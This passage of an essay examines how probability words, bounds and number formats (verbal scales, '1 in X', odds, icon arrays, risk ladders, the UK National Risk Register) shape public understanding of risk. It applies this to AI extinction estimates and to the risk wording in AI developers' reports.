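The directive's ranges are adjacent, while the IPCC's overlap, so an outcome with a 5% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" on the IPCC scale. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that this isn't intuitive, since a reader could easily assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

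A risk of 11%, just inside Hubinger's range, is "almost certainly not" on Kent's chart, "very unlikely" in ICD 203 and "unlikely" on the IPCC scale. Under the European Commission's 1998 guidelines, a medicine's leaflet would describe a side effect with that probability as "very common". *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter et al., 2014) reproduces these guidelines, which use "common" for 1–10%, "uncommon" for 0.1–1%, "rare" for 0.01–0.1% and "very rare" for anything below that. The medical usage makes sense because a doctor who prescribes a medicine every day will soon see many patients with a side effect that one in nine of them get. But extinction can happen only once, so words for frequency suit it poorly.

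### How far readers depart from the scales

David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public interprets the IPCC's probability words, using sentences from its reports. In one study, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, some people could click a link to the official table, while others saw the numbers in brackets after each phrase. Interpretations were consistent with the IPCC's scale 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. People with the link opened it only about one time in eight.

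Another of Budescu's studies included a group with no guide. Its members' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time, compared with 19% for people who had the table and 30% for people who saw brackets. On average, participants took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%, both close to even odds, although the IPCC uses the words to mean under 33% and over 66%. Perhaps some people answered 50% when they had no idea, which would pull both averages towards the middle.

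Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight statements from American intelligence reports, such as a judgment that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse. For each statement, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant. The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together, an overlap of 53%.

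| How participants could see the official numbers | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures understate how well readers understood the terms, because the measure gives a narrow range a low score even when it falls within the official one. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 10–15% is entirely within the official range but scores only 33%. The best estimates are a fairer measure and show the same advantage for brackets. Only about half of the participants given a link or pop-up used it even once. A company that defines its risk words in an appendix should therefore expect many readers never to see the definitions.

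The gap is widest in medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how laypeople understand probability words and whether they prefer them to numbers. The last column gives the average estimates, pooled across studies.

| Word | European Commission's range | Average reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
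| Very common | 10% or more | 60% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% |

If a million people take a medicine with a "rare" side effect, at most 1,000 of them should get it, but the average reader would expect 100,000 to. Individual estimates ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so one patient can take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another patient takes "common" to mean.

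These studies mostly asked people to translate words into numbers, something they seldom do in ordinary life. The ten randomised trials that Büchter and colleagues reviewed are better evidence that the words themselves mislead. Participants read leaflets that were identical except that some described side effects in words and others in numbers. For side effects in the Commission's "common" range, people who read the word gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number. For "rare" side effects, the difference was about 10 points. Readers of the words were also less willing to take the medicine. But only 9% to 50% of the people who had just read the correct figure reported it correctly. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and nearly all the participants were imagining that they needed the drug.

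A milder word might not solve the problem either. Büchter and colleagues mention a general-practice study in which patients took "rarely" to mean 7.5% and "almost never" to mean 9.9%. Participants in Wintle and colleagues' study read "almost no chance" as a higher probability than the directive assigns to it, and "almost certain" as a lower one. People seem to interpret extreme words as closer to the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand may therefore have no word that conveys it, since even "almost no chance" could leave hearers with an estimate many times too high.

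### Pointing towards an outcome or away from it

Two phrases can stand for the same probability but draw hearers' attention to different things, a property psychologists call directionality. Someone who says "there's a small chance the bakery is still open" might add "because they sometimes stay late on Fridays". Someone who says "it's unlikely the bakery is still open" would more naturally add "because it's nearly seven". "A chance", "possible" and "likely" have positive directionality, which means they draw attention to the event happening. "Unlikely", "doubtful" and "not certain" have negative directionality and draw attention to it not happening. A phrase with positive directionality can still be bad news, as when "a small chance of cancer" draws attention to having cancer.

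Two phrases can convey the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun told one group that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of helping, and another that it was "quite uncertain" to help. Nearly three times as many people endorsed the treatment in the first group, even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

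Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, asked whether directionality also affects what people think about the science behind a forecast. The IPCC recommends negative phrases for low probabilities. Across eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants, the researchers compared these with positive phrases for similar probabilities. (In a preregistered experiment, researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so they can't later choose whichever analysis looks best.)

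In the first experiment, 301 people in the UK did four short tasks. They translated a phrase into a percentage. They completed a flood forecast with a reason for or against flooding. They imagined a scientist in a televised discussion saying, for example, that a 3°C rise in temperatures was "unlikely", and judged whether she agreed with the other scientists. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount that fitted the phrase.

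| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| "A small probability" | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| "A small possibility" | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The four phrases conveyed about the same probability, but people were roughly twice as likely to think that the scientist disagreed with her colleagues with "unlikely" as with "a small probability". Most people also took an "unlikely" rise to be one outside the projections. When the researchers repeated the tasks with a simpler graph and 481 new participants, 60% did this for "unlikely" and only 11% for "a small possibility". Misreading the graph doesn't explain this, because most participants could say correctly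 how many climate models had produced each result, and they chose values outside the projections just as often as the rest.

A forecaster who calls a one-metre rise "unlikely" may mean that a few models predict it, while her audience thinks none do. Adding a number in brackets can correct the probability that readers infer without correcting their idea of the outcome. According to *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, people still tended to choose values at or above the top of the range when the phrase was "unlikely (20% chance)".

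In their third experiment, Juanchich and colleagues put the phrases into newspaper headlines, because a televised debate might lead people to expect disagreement. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, "a small possibility" led people to think that far more scientists would agree and that the evidence was more solid. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the effect on perceived agreement was much smaller, and the effect on how solid the evidence seemed was too small to distinguish from chance.

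The fifth experiment included a numerical version. The 802 participants each read one of four statements about global warming reaching 3°C, all attributed to the IPCC, and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree.

| Statement about warming of 3°C | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Readers who focused on its happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability | 59 | 75% |
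| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The percentage behaved like "a small probability". Turning the sentence round to say what is "likely" not to happen was no better than "unlikely".

The lower scores for consensus may have another explanation, however. People who expect a lot of warming may think that a scientist who calls it "unlikely" is wrong, and conclude that other scientists would say so. The sixth experiment, with 873 participants, supports this. The wording strongly affected perceived agreement when the forecast was for less warming than people expected, but had little or no effect when it was for more. Juanchich and colleagues therefore haven't shown that "unlikely" always suggests that experts disagree. AI extinction goes well beyond what most people expect, so the wording might make little difference to how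 many experts they think agree. It could still affect whether they look for reasons why extinction could happen or why it won't, because the effect on attention was much more consistent.

### Choosing a phrase for a severe but improbable harm

A person who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can truthfully say "it is very unlikely that AI will kill everyone" or "there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone". If the purpose is to get people to prepare, the second wording is better. The first prompts them to think of reasons why nothing will happen, and perhaps to assume that no serious evidence supports the possibility of extinction. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fewer players of a computer game evacuated when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

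"Unlikely" is still the right word for some purposes, such as getting people to set an idea aside. Juanchich and colleagues give the example of saying that climate change is unlikely to be natural. Someone who thinks there is no good case for expecting extinction by 2030 can fairly call it "very unlikely", because the phrase conveys both the low probability and the opinion that the claim lacks support.

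Choosing "unlikely" to avoid alarm doesn't dependably calm people. In the fifth experiment, the four statements left readers about equally concerned. One participant remarked that the negative version could be alarming because it sounded like a denial that the problem was serious. In the sixth, however, "a small probability" raised concern about climate change more than "unlikely" did. When the softer wording does calm people, it does so by drawing their attention away from the harm without giving them a better idea of its probability, so they may be less alarmed but also less prepared. It would be more honest to state both the chance of the harm and the chance of escaping it. A worried resident who hears "A one in twenty chance that the dam fails this winter, and nineteen in twenty that it holds" can judge how much reassurance is warranted, and the wording doesn't suggest that she can forget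 about the dam.

### The same word for a worse outcome

The severity of an outcome can also change the number that hearers attach to a probability word. In the simplest version of this severity effect, people interpret "a slight chance" of a deadly flood as a higher probability than "a slight chance" of a puddle in the garden.

The effect of an event's severity on how people interpret a probability phrase is difficult to test because events also differ in their base rates, or how often they usually happen. People take "a slight chance of snow" to mean a higher probability in Oslo than in Rome, because snow is more common there. Severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones, so their low base rates may lower people's estimates while their severity raises them. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton examined both influences in 1990, using medical examples. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner varied the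 severity of an environmental hazard in ways meant to leave its base rate unchanged, and found that people gave higher numbers to the same phrase when the outcome was worse.

One possible explanation is tact. Doctors sometimes say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients who know this will raise their estimate. Another explanation is that underestimating a danger can do more harm than overestimating it. A householder who overestimates the chance of a flood wastes a weekend filling sandbags, but one who underestimates it may lose his home, so householders have reason to err on the high side. Severe outcomes may also be easier to imagine or remember. If tact were the whole explanation, the effect should disappear when the speaker has no reason to spare anybody's feelings, as in a technical report about an uninhabited island. If the greater harm from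 underestimating were the whole explanation, the effect should be weaker when the hearer can do nothing about the danger.

Medical studies have found the opposite. In Andreadis and colleagues' pooled results, people took a "rare" side effect to have a 10% chance if it was severe and a 14% chance if it was mild. For "common" side effects, the figures were 43% and 50%. The differences are modest, and each average comes from only three studies. Patients may also know that medicines with frequent severe side effects are seldom sold, in which case the base rate would explain the result. The severity effect is therefore probably real under controlled conditions, but people who warn of a disaster can't count on it to raise or lower their audience's estimates. Human extinction is an extreme case in both severity and base rate, since nothing could be much worse and it has never happened.

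### "Could", "can" and "may"

Coxon's "could" doesn't indicate how probable the catastrophe is. Taken literally, "AI could kill us all" is true whether the probability is one in a billion or 99%. Kent treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms of "possible". To illustrate the problem, he wrote that in a race between ten horses it is possible that any of them will win, even the one with three legs.

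Hearers don't take words like "possible" literally. In Andreadis and colleagues' review, the average reader took "possible" to mean a 43% chance. This is understandable, because people don't usually mention possibilities they consider negligible. A friend who says "you could miss your train" thinks the risk is high enough that you should hurry.

Teigen and Petra Filkuková found in 2013 that speakers tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, and that hearers then take that outcome to be fairly probable. Suppose a courier's parcels take between one and ten days, and only one in fifty takes all ten. The courier will reasonably say that delivery "can take ten days", because nine would be too low. A customer who hears this may well think, also reasonably, that ten days is normal, and plan for it or complain that the company is always slow.

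A speaker who says "AI could kill all humans" has named the worst of the things AI might do, without saying how likely it is. Two hearers can quote the sentence accurately and still understand different probabilities. One who treats "could" as a rough forecast will assign a much higher probability than the word supports, while one who remembers that "could" also covers very unlikely events may dismiss it.

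### A 10% chance that AI could kill all humans

Adding a percentage doesn't solve the problem if "could" stays in the sentence. Hubinger put "could" and his percentage in separate sentences, but the CBS News headline combined them into a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans. That wording gives the probability of a possibility, which can be read in at least three ways.

The most natural reading is that "could" adds nothing. People say "there's a 10% chance it could rain" when they mean a 10% chance of rain. On this reading, the probability of extinction is 10%, which is most likely what Hubinger meant.

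"Could" can also refer to an ability. "There's a 10% chance the dog could open the gate" is about whether the dog is strong or clever enough, and a dog that can open a gate may still sleep all afternoon. Let A be that AI becomes able to kill all humans, and E that it does so. Since E can't happen without A,

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A).

If there is a 25% chance that an AI with this ability would use it to kill everyone, reading the 10% as P(A) makes the probability of extinction 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%. Reading it as P(E) makes P(A) 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%. Both probabilities are four times higher under the second reading.

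Finally, "could" may mean only that an outcome isn't impossible. The sentence then means that there is a 10% chance that extinction is possible and a 90% chance that it is impossible. Someone who doubts that superintelligence can exist might say this. Their overall probability of extinction would be at most 10%, and perhaps far lower.

"More than" makes the ability reading even less informative. If there is a more than 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, the probability that it does so could be almost anything, because the sentence sets a minimum only for the ability. Kent advised analysts not to write that something "might be possible", and the same advice applies here. "A more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans" is shorter and has only one of the three meanings.

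### Risk words in developers' documents

AI companies also use verbal probabilities about their own models. In 2026, Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, described the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Readers can tell that the company judged the risk to be higher for Opus 5.5, but not how much higher, because a small increase can move a risk across the boundary between two labels while a tenfold increase can leave it within one.

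"Low risk" is harder to interpret than "unlikely", because "risk" can refer to the probability of a harm, its severity or both. Writers and readers can also differ widely on how probable a "low" risk is. In 1996, Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed calling a medical risk "low" only if its probability was under 0.01%. Dianne Berry and colleagues later found that students and doctors took "low risk" to mean about 5–10%, at least 500 times as much. To judge whether a "low" risk is acceptable for a model that millions of people use, a reader needs to know the harm, the period and roughly what range of probabilities the company would call low.

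In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. The phrase describes the state of the evidence but gives no probability. An engineer who hasn't inspected a bridge can't rule out a crack, and neither can one who has seen a suspicious line in the concrete, but the second has much more reason to close the road. Alan Barnes, who introduced numerical probabilities in a Canadian intelligence unit, considered "it cannot be ruled out" too vague to be useful in an estimate.

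The phrase can still be useful as a rule for action. If a company applies its strictest precautions whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability, it can act without proof that the ability exists or agreement on a percentage. But the phrase doesn't imply that the model is probably dangerous, or that the danger is remote. To make its wording less vague, Barnes's unit printed a score out of ten after each phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, the analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared the numbers would look scientifically calculated, but they got used to it.

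## Number formats for small probabilities

Barnes's scores out of ten can't express a risk of one in a thousand, which would round to zero. Many people also mentally round such a risk to zero and ignore it, while others worry about it far more than its size warrants. How the writer presents the number partly determines which reaction a reader has.

### Too little weight or too much

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noted both reactions in 1979, when they introduced prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. The standard theory had been that people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. As *Rediscovering Risk* explains, prospect theory replaces the probability with a weight that reflects how people perceive it, and their choices indicate that they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed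 this formula for the weight:

w(p) = pᵞ / [pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ]^(1/γ)

"Advances in Prospect Theory" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) models the weight people give a probability p when they make decisions as p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The paper estimates γ at 0.69 for losses, which gives a loss with a probability of 0.001 a weight of about 0.0084. People therefore treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss roughly as they should treat a 1 in 120 chance. For example, a man who knows his phone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking this month may still pay eight times too much to insure it.

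The same formula gives 1 in 10,000 a weight of about 0.0017, so a tenfold drop in risk reduces the weight only about fivefold. These values are rough, because Tversky and Kahneman studied gambles for money with probabilities of at least 1%. The curve also can't describe people who ignore a small risk altogether.

People may be even less sensitive to the size of a risk when the outcome is frightening. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, they may value eliminating two such risks almost equally even when one is 20 times as probable as the other, because they think about the outcome and hardly consider its probability. They will therefore pay too much to reduce a risk of 0.001 to zero.

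In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant, compared this with other risks such as dying in a car accident, and tested whether people could tell which plants were safer. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, in particular comparison scenarios at known points on the probability scale. Their explanation is that some quantities are hard to evaluate alone. For example, most shoppers don't know whether 48 decibels is loud for a dishwasher until they see the figures for other dishwashers.

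### One risk in six formats

Imagine a chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious leak over the next ten years. Its owners could describe that risk in any of these ways:

| Format | The plant's risk |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.1% over ten years |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 over ten years |
| Frequency with a fixed denominator | 10 in every 10,000 such plants over ten years |
| Annual rate | About 0.01% a year |
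| Odds | 999 to 1 against a leak over ten years |
| Chart | 1,000 small squares, one of them red |

A percentage is compact, but readers need to know what it is a percentage of. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it names no group. The guide instead recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", which gives both the group and the period. Small percentages also need decimals, which readers find harder than whole numbers.

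Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, recommend percentages as the main format. They surveyed 5,520 people in the UK to test ways of stating a person's chance of dying if they caught the disease, with risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. For balance, they advise also giving the number of deaths expected among 10,000 similar people, because this makes the same risk seem higher than a percentage does. The effects were generally small.

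### The "1 in X" effect

Many doctors like to say "1 in 200" because it sounds simple. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) found that it also sounds more likely than "5 in 1,000". In each experiment, participants in Italy read about one risk in one randomly assigned format and rated how probable it seemed.

| Risk | Participants | Formats | Average with "1 in X" | Average with the other format |
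|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 63 | 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000 | 3.8 out of 7 | 3.1 |
| Hepatitis A | 80 | 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000 | 3.9 out of 7 | 2.9 |
| Down syndrome | 100 | 1 in 12 or 10 in 120 | 7.5 out of 11 | 6.2 |
| Malaria, with a description of coloured balls in a jar | 81 | 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000 | 3.7 out of 7 | 3.1 |
| Down syndrome, no chart | 96 | 1 in 10 or 10 in 100 | 7.4 out of 11 | 5.6 |
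| Down syndrome, with a chart | 96 | 1 in 10 or 10 in 100 | 5.9 out of 11 | 6.0 |

The ratings hardly differed when neither format began with "1 in", as with 3 in 48 and 10 in 160. The effect therefore seems to come from the "1" rather than the size of the second number. Perhaps it is easier to picture a single victim, or to imagine being that victim, but Pighin and colleagues didn't test this.

They also tried the malaria question on 56 doctors, who gave both versions an average of 4.5. But the margin of error allowed for a difference of up to 0.7 points, as large as the one among the patients, so this is only weak evidence that the format doesn't affect doctors.

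Later studies suggest that the effect is real but smaller. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which gave no statistically significant result. Combining all five with the original experiments (1,131 participants in total) gave an average difference of 0.42 standard deviations. At that size, a random reader of "1 in X" would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other format about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

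These ratings couldn't show which format misled people, since "1 in 200" might have corrected a tendency to underestimate. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *“1-in-X” bias*, tested this by having most of their 975 participants answer on numerical scales. People overestimated the risk by an average of 6.0 percentage points with "1 in X" and 3.5 with the other format. People with poor numeracy overestimated more overall, but the choice of format didn't affect them more than others.

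The format can also change decisions slightly. The UK's National Health Service website gave the chance of mental side effects from the steroid prednisolone as 1 in 20, while the drug's leaflet gave it as 5 in 100. Sirota and Juanchich, in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, used this drug in two of three experiments with 1,912 people in the UK. Across all three, the odds of refusing the drug, or of cancelling a trip because of malaria, were 1.32 times as high when the risk was given as "1 in X". If 20% of patients would refuse after reading "5 in 100", this implies that about 25% would refuse after reading "1 in 20". The choices were hypothetical. The pooled effect was smaller than the effect in either of the first two experiments, so the effect must have been smaller still in the third, whose sample roughly matched the UK's adult population.

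A journalist who changes "10%" to "one in ten" may therefore make an extinction estimate sound more likely without changing its value. The experiments were about illness and side effects, though, so the size of the effect for extinction is a guess.

### Fixed denominators and ratio bias

The "1 in X" format has another disadvantage when people compare risks, because a larger X means a smaller risk. A tenant choosing between flats with flood risks of 1 in 250 and 1 in 400 has to remember that 1 in 400 is the lower risk. With a fixed denominator, the risks are 40 and 25 in 10,000, and the larger number is the larger risk.

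But people sometimes pay too much attention to the first number, a tendency psychologists call ratio bias. Kirkpatrick and Epstein found that people prefer a lottery with 10 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10, although the chances are equal. Participants in a study by Yamagishi even rated a disease that kills 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 in 100.

Ratio bias makes "10 in 100" seem larger than "1 in 10", while the "1 in X" effect makes it seem smaller. According to Sirota and colleagues, the main difference is that people in ratio-bias studies typically compare two ratios side by side, whereas people in "1 in X" studies judge one ratio alone. Ten winning tickets look like more when seen beside one, but a patient who hears only "1 in 10" has no other ratio to compare it with. Yamagishi's participants did judge the risks separately, but he told them the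 denominator only at the start of each session, so they may have lost track of it.

Official advice can overlook this distinction. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (2023), a review of research on health communication, reports that "1 in 10" seems less probable than the same ratio written with larger numbers. A doctor who relied on this finding to reassure a patient about a single risk might well alarm her.

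Frequencies fit extinction badly for a different reason. "Ten in every 100 people" describes a harm that affects some people and not others, but extinction kills everyone or doesn't happen. A reader who takes "a 10% chance of extinction" to mean "10% of people will die" has the right expected number of deaths but misunderstands the outcome. "In 10 of 100 possible futures" avoids that mistake, although it may suggest that the figure comes from an actual count.

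### Annual rates and odds

The plant's annual rate of 0.01% looks ten times smaller than its ten-year risk, so a company that wants to reassure its neighbours has a reason to prefer the annual rate. An annual rate is useful for comparing risks stated over different periods, but it is misleading when the danger changes over time. If the leak can happen only when engineers replace a tank in the ninth year, the risk is 0.1% in that year and zero in the other nine.

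Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A 10% risk has odds of 9 to 1 against, which careless readers may confuse with a 1 in 9 chance. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), 329 people each read medical test results in two formats, one using counts of people and the other using odds with likelihood ratios, which show how much a test result changes the odds. Participants found the odds format much harder to understand, with a median rating of −15 against 19 for counts, yet they judged the same test more accurate in that format. The likelihood ratios may have caused most of the difficulty, but odds still offer little advantage for a general audience unless its members are used to betting.

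### Showing the people who escape

In the experiment with charts, Pighin and colleagues used an icon array, which shows everyone at risk, with those who would be affected in colour. As the table shows, the "1 in X" effect disappeared, and both groups gave ratings close to those of people who had read "10 in 100" without a chart. The description of coloured balls in a jar had contained the same information but hadn't helped. The evidence for the chart is promising but not strong, because the reduction in the effect was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

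What a chart leaves out also affects how large a risk seems. Eric Stone and colleagues (2018) showed people pairs of low risks and asked how different the risks seemed and how much a reduction was worth. They varied whether the number harmed and the number at risk appeared as text or as pictures. According to Flynn and Li's summary, perceived risk was lower when both numbers took the same form, because people could more easily see one as a proportion of the other. A poster that draws four injured workers and leaves "out of 1,000,000" in small print encourages people to react to the four. Flynn and Li suggest that health campaigns may sometimes want that reaction, but such a campaign is trying to persuade people, not just inform them.

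Icon arrays can also make probabilities easier to work with. In *Too Worried to Judge* (2018), participants judged risks of breast cancer and high blood pressure. They rated the information a fifth to a quarter less difficult with icons than with written frequencies, and their estimates reflected differences in probability better.

Icon arrays are harder to use for small risks, however. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) notes that a typical array has 100 figures. The plant's risk would be a tenth of a figure on that scale, so showing it as one whole figure would take an array of 1,000. A risk of one in a million would take a million figures.

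### Risk ladders

A risk ladder is a vertical scale with familiar risks marked at different heights. It needs far less space than an icon array. On a linear ladder one metre tall that runs from zero to 10%, the plant's 0.1% risk is one centimetre from the bottom, where it is hard to distinguish from smaller risks. On a logarithmic ladder, each rung has ten times the probability of the one below. If that ladder runs from 0.001% to 10%, the plant's risk is halfway up. Readers can distinguish small risks on this ladder, but they may think a 0.1% risk is about half as likely as a 10% risk, when it is a hundredth as likely. Freeman and colleagues say it isn't clear whether people can judge relative sizes on such scales.

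They recommend a linear scale that stops at a suitable maximum, with descriptions of people who face different levels of the same risk. A reader could compare herself with, say, an elderly man who has heart disease. People found this comparison more helpful than a list of other dangers. This finding is consistent with Kunreuther and colleagues' recommendation to use comparisons if the best comparison changes the probability and keeps the harm the same.

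Comparisons often fail because the harms differ as well as the probabilities. "This plant is less dangerous than driving" may be true of the chance of death and still annoy the people who live next to the plant. A driver chooses to drive, has some control over the danger and benefits from the journey. The neighbours may have no such choice, control or benefit, and a single leak could kill hundreds of them. Freeman and colleagues consider it hard, if not impossible, to choose a comparison that informs without also persuading.

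Extinction would kill everybody, so forecasters can't compare people who face different levels of risk, but they can compare the probabilities of extinction from different causes over the same period. For example, the superforecasters gave 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and 1% for extinction from any cause. These figures show that they considered AI a large part of a small total risk, but not whether a 0.38% risk is acceptable.

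### A plane with a 10% chance of crashing

Axios' comparison with a Boeing safety chief is more vivid, and a simple version is worth testing. If someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, is that like boarding a plane with a 10% chance of crashing?

The passenger faces a 10% risk during a flight of a few hours, while the world would face the same risk over ten years. Spread evenly over that decade, the risk is about 1 in 35,000 a day. The shorter period makes the plane feel more urgent, though the total risk is the same.

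The plane comparison greatly understates the severity and reach of extinction. When a crash kills 200 people, their families, their countries and the airline's competitors survive. At a probability of 10%, the expected number of deaths is 20 for the plane and about 800 million for extinction, not counting people who would have been born later.

The plane comparison is most misleading about choice, because it assumes a safe alternative and so makes the decision look easy. A passenger can refuse to board and take another flight tomorrow with little trouble, but no individual can leave a world in which companies are building superintelligence. Governments might stop them all, but that could mean giving up medicines and other benefits, and Amodei argues that going too slowly has its own dangers.

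Comparing a 10% chance of AI catastrophe to a plane with a 10% chance of crashing helps correct the mistake of hearing "10%" as "probably fine" and no longer thinking about it. No airline would fly that plane, and few people would board it. The comparison doesn't support the estimate itself, and it can't settle what to do about AI, because that depends on the alternatives.

### "More than 10%" and "less than 10%"

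Hubinger gave only a lower bound. If a forecaster's estimate is exactly 10%, she can truthfully say "more than 5%" or "less than 20%". If it wavers between 8% and 12%, she might write "more than 10%" one day and "less than 10%" the next without having significantly changed her mind.

People may draw opposite conclusions from a probability stated as a lower bound and one stated as an upper bound. Hohle and Teigen (2017), in *More than 50 percent or less than 70 percent chance*, ran three experiments with climate forecasts that used one or the other, such as a "more than 70%" or a "less than 90%" chance of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific. "More than" drew attention to the event happening, and "less than" to its not happening. Numbers can therefore direct attention in the same way as "a small chance" and "unlikely" do. "More than 10%" suggests that the risk is worryingly high, while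 "less than 10%" sounds reassuring, even if the speaker's estimate is 9.9%.

A lower bound can also hide whether a risk has changed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated that even if companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks, the likelihood of catastrophic harm would stay above 10% in several areas, such as weapons and cyberattacks or inequality and unemployment. That could mean a fall from 60% to 11% or no fall at all. "Above 10%" is enough for a rule that requires action at 10%, but someone deciding how much to spend on precautions needs to know how far above 10% the risk is.

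### Likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register

Governments that plan for many rare disasters often use probability bands, which avoid some false precision and put every risk on one scale. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), intended for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups, covers 95 risks and scores their likelihood from 1 to 5, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026). The labels below come from a local register by Staffordshire Prepared (2026), which uses the same bands.

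| Score | Likelihood | Out of 1,000 | Staffordshire's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 2 | Very low |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 2–10 | Low |
| 3 | 1–5% | 10–50 | Medium |
| 4 | 5–25% | 50–250 | High |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 250 | Very high |

Each boundary is five times the one below it, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. A 10% risk is "high" in the register but "very unlikely" in American intelligence reports. The labels differ because all the risks in the register are relatively improbable, as The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023) reported of an earlier edition. Officials need labels that distinguish between these risks, while intelligence analysts also have to describe events that will almost certainly happen.

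As of 2026, the UK government gives a future pandemic a 5–25% likelihood and the highest impact score. The likelihood refers to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, so 5–25% is the chance of a pandemic that severe, not of any pandemic. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how departments estimated a percentage from data, models and expert analysis, then converted it into a score.

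Officials assess the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of attacks over two, because malicious threats can change faster. If Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years were spread evenly, it would be about 5.1% over five years, a score of 4, and 2.1% over two years, a score of 3. To choose between these scores, officials would have to decide whether an AI killing people without anyone's instructions is an attack or an accident.

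The lowest probability band covers very different risks. According to The Record, an earlier edition put the probability of a radiation release from an overseas nuclear site below 0.2%. The imaginary chemical plant's risk of 0.05% over five years would get the same score as a risk of one in a billion. The impact scale has a similar limit at the top, where even a disaster that leaves no survivors can score no higher than 5.

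The register has no likelihood score for AI itself. The government treats AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. It also considers how AI affects the risks that do have scores, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

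## Saying how uncertain the probability itself is

The likelihood bands in the National Risk Register show how probable a risk is, but not how uncertain that probability is. An official who is sure that the probability is 12% and one who can't decide between 6% and 24% would both score the risk 4. A single percentage has the same limitation, since "10%" can come from thousands of past cases or from two specialists who flatly disagree.

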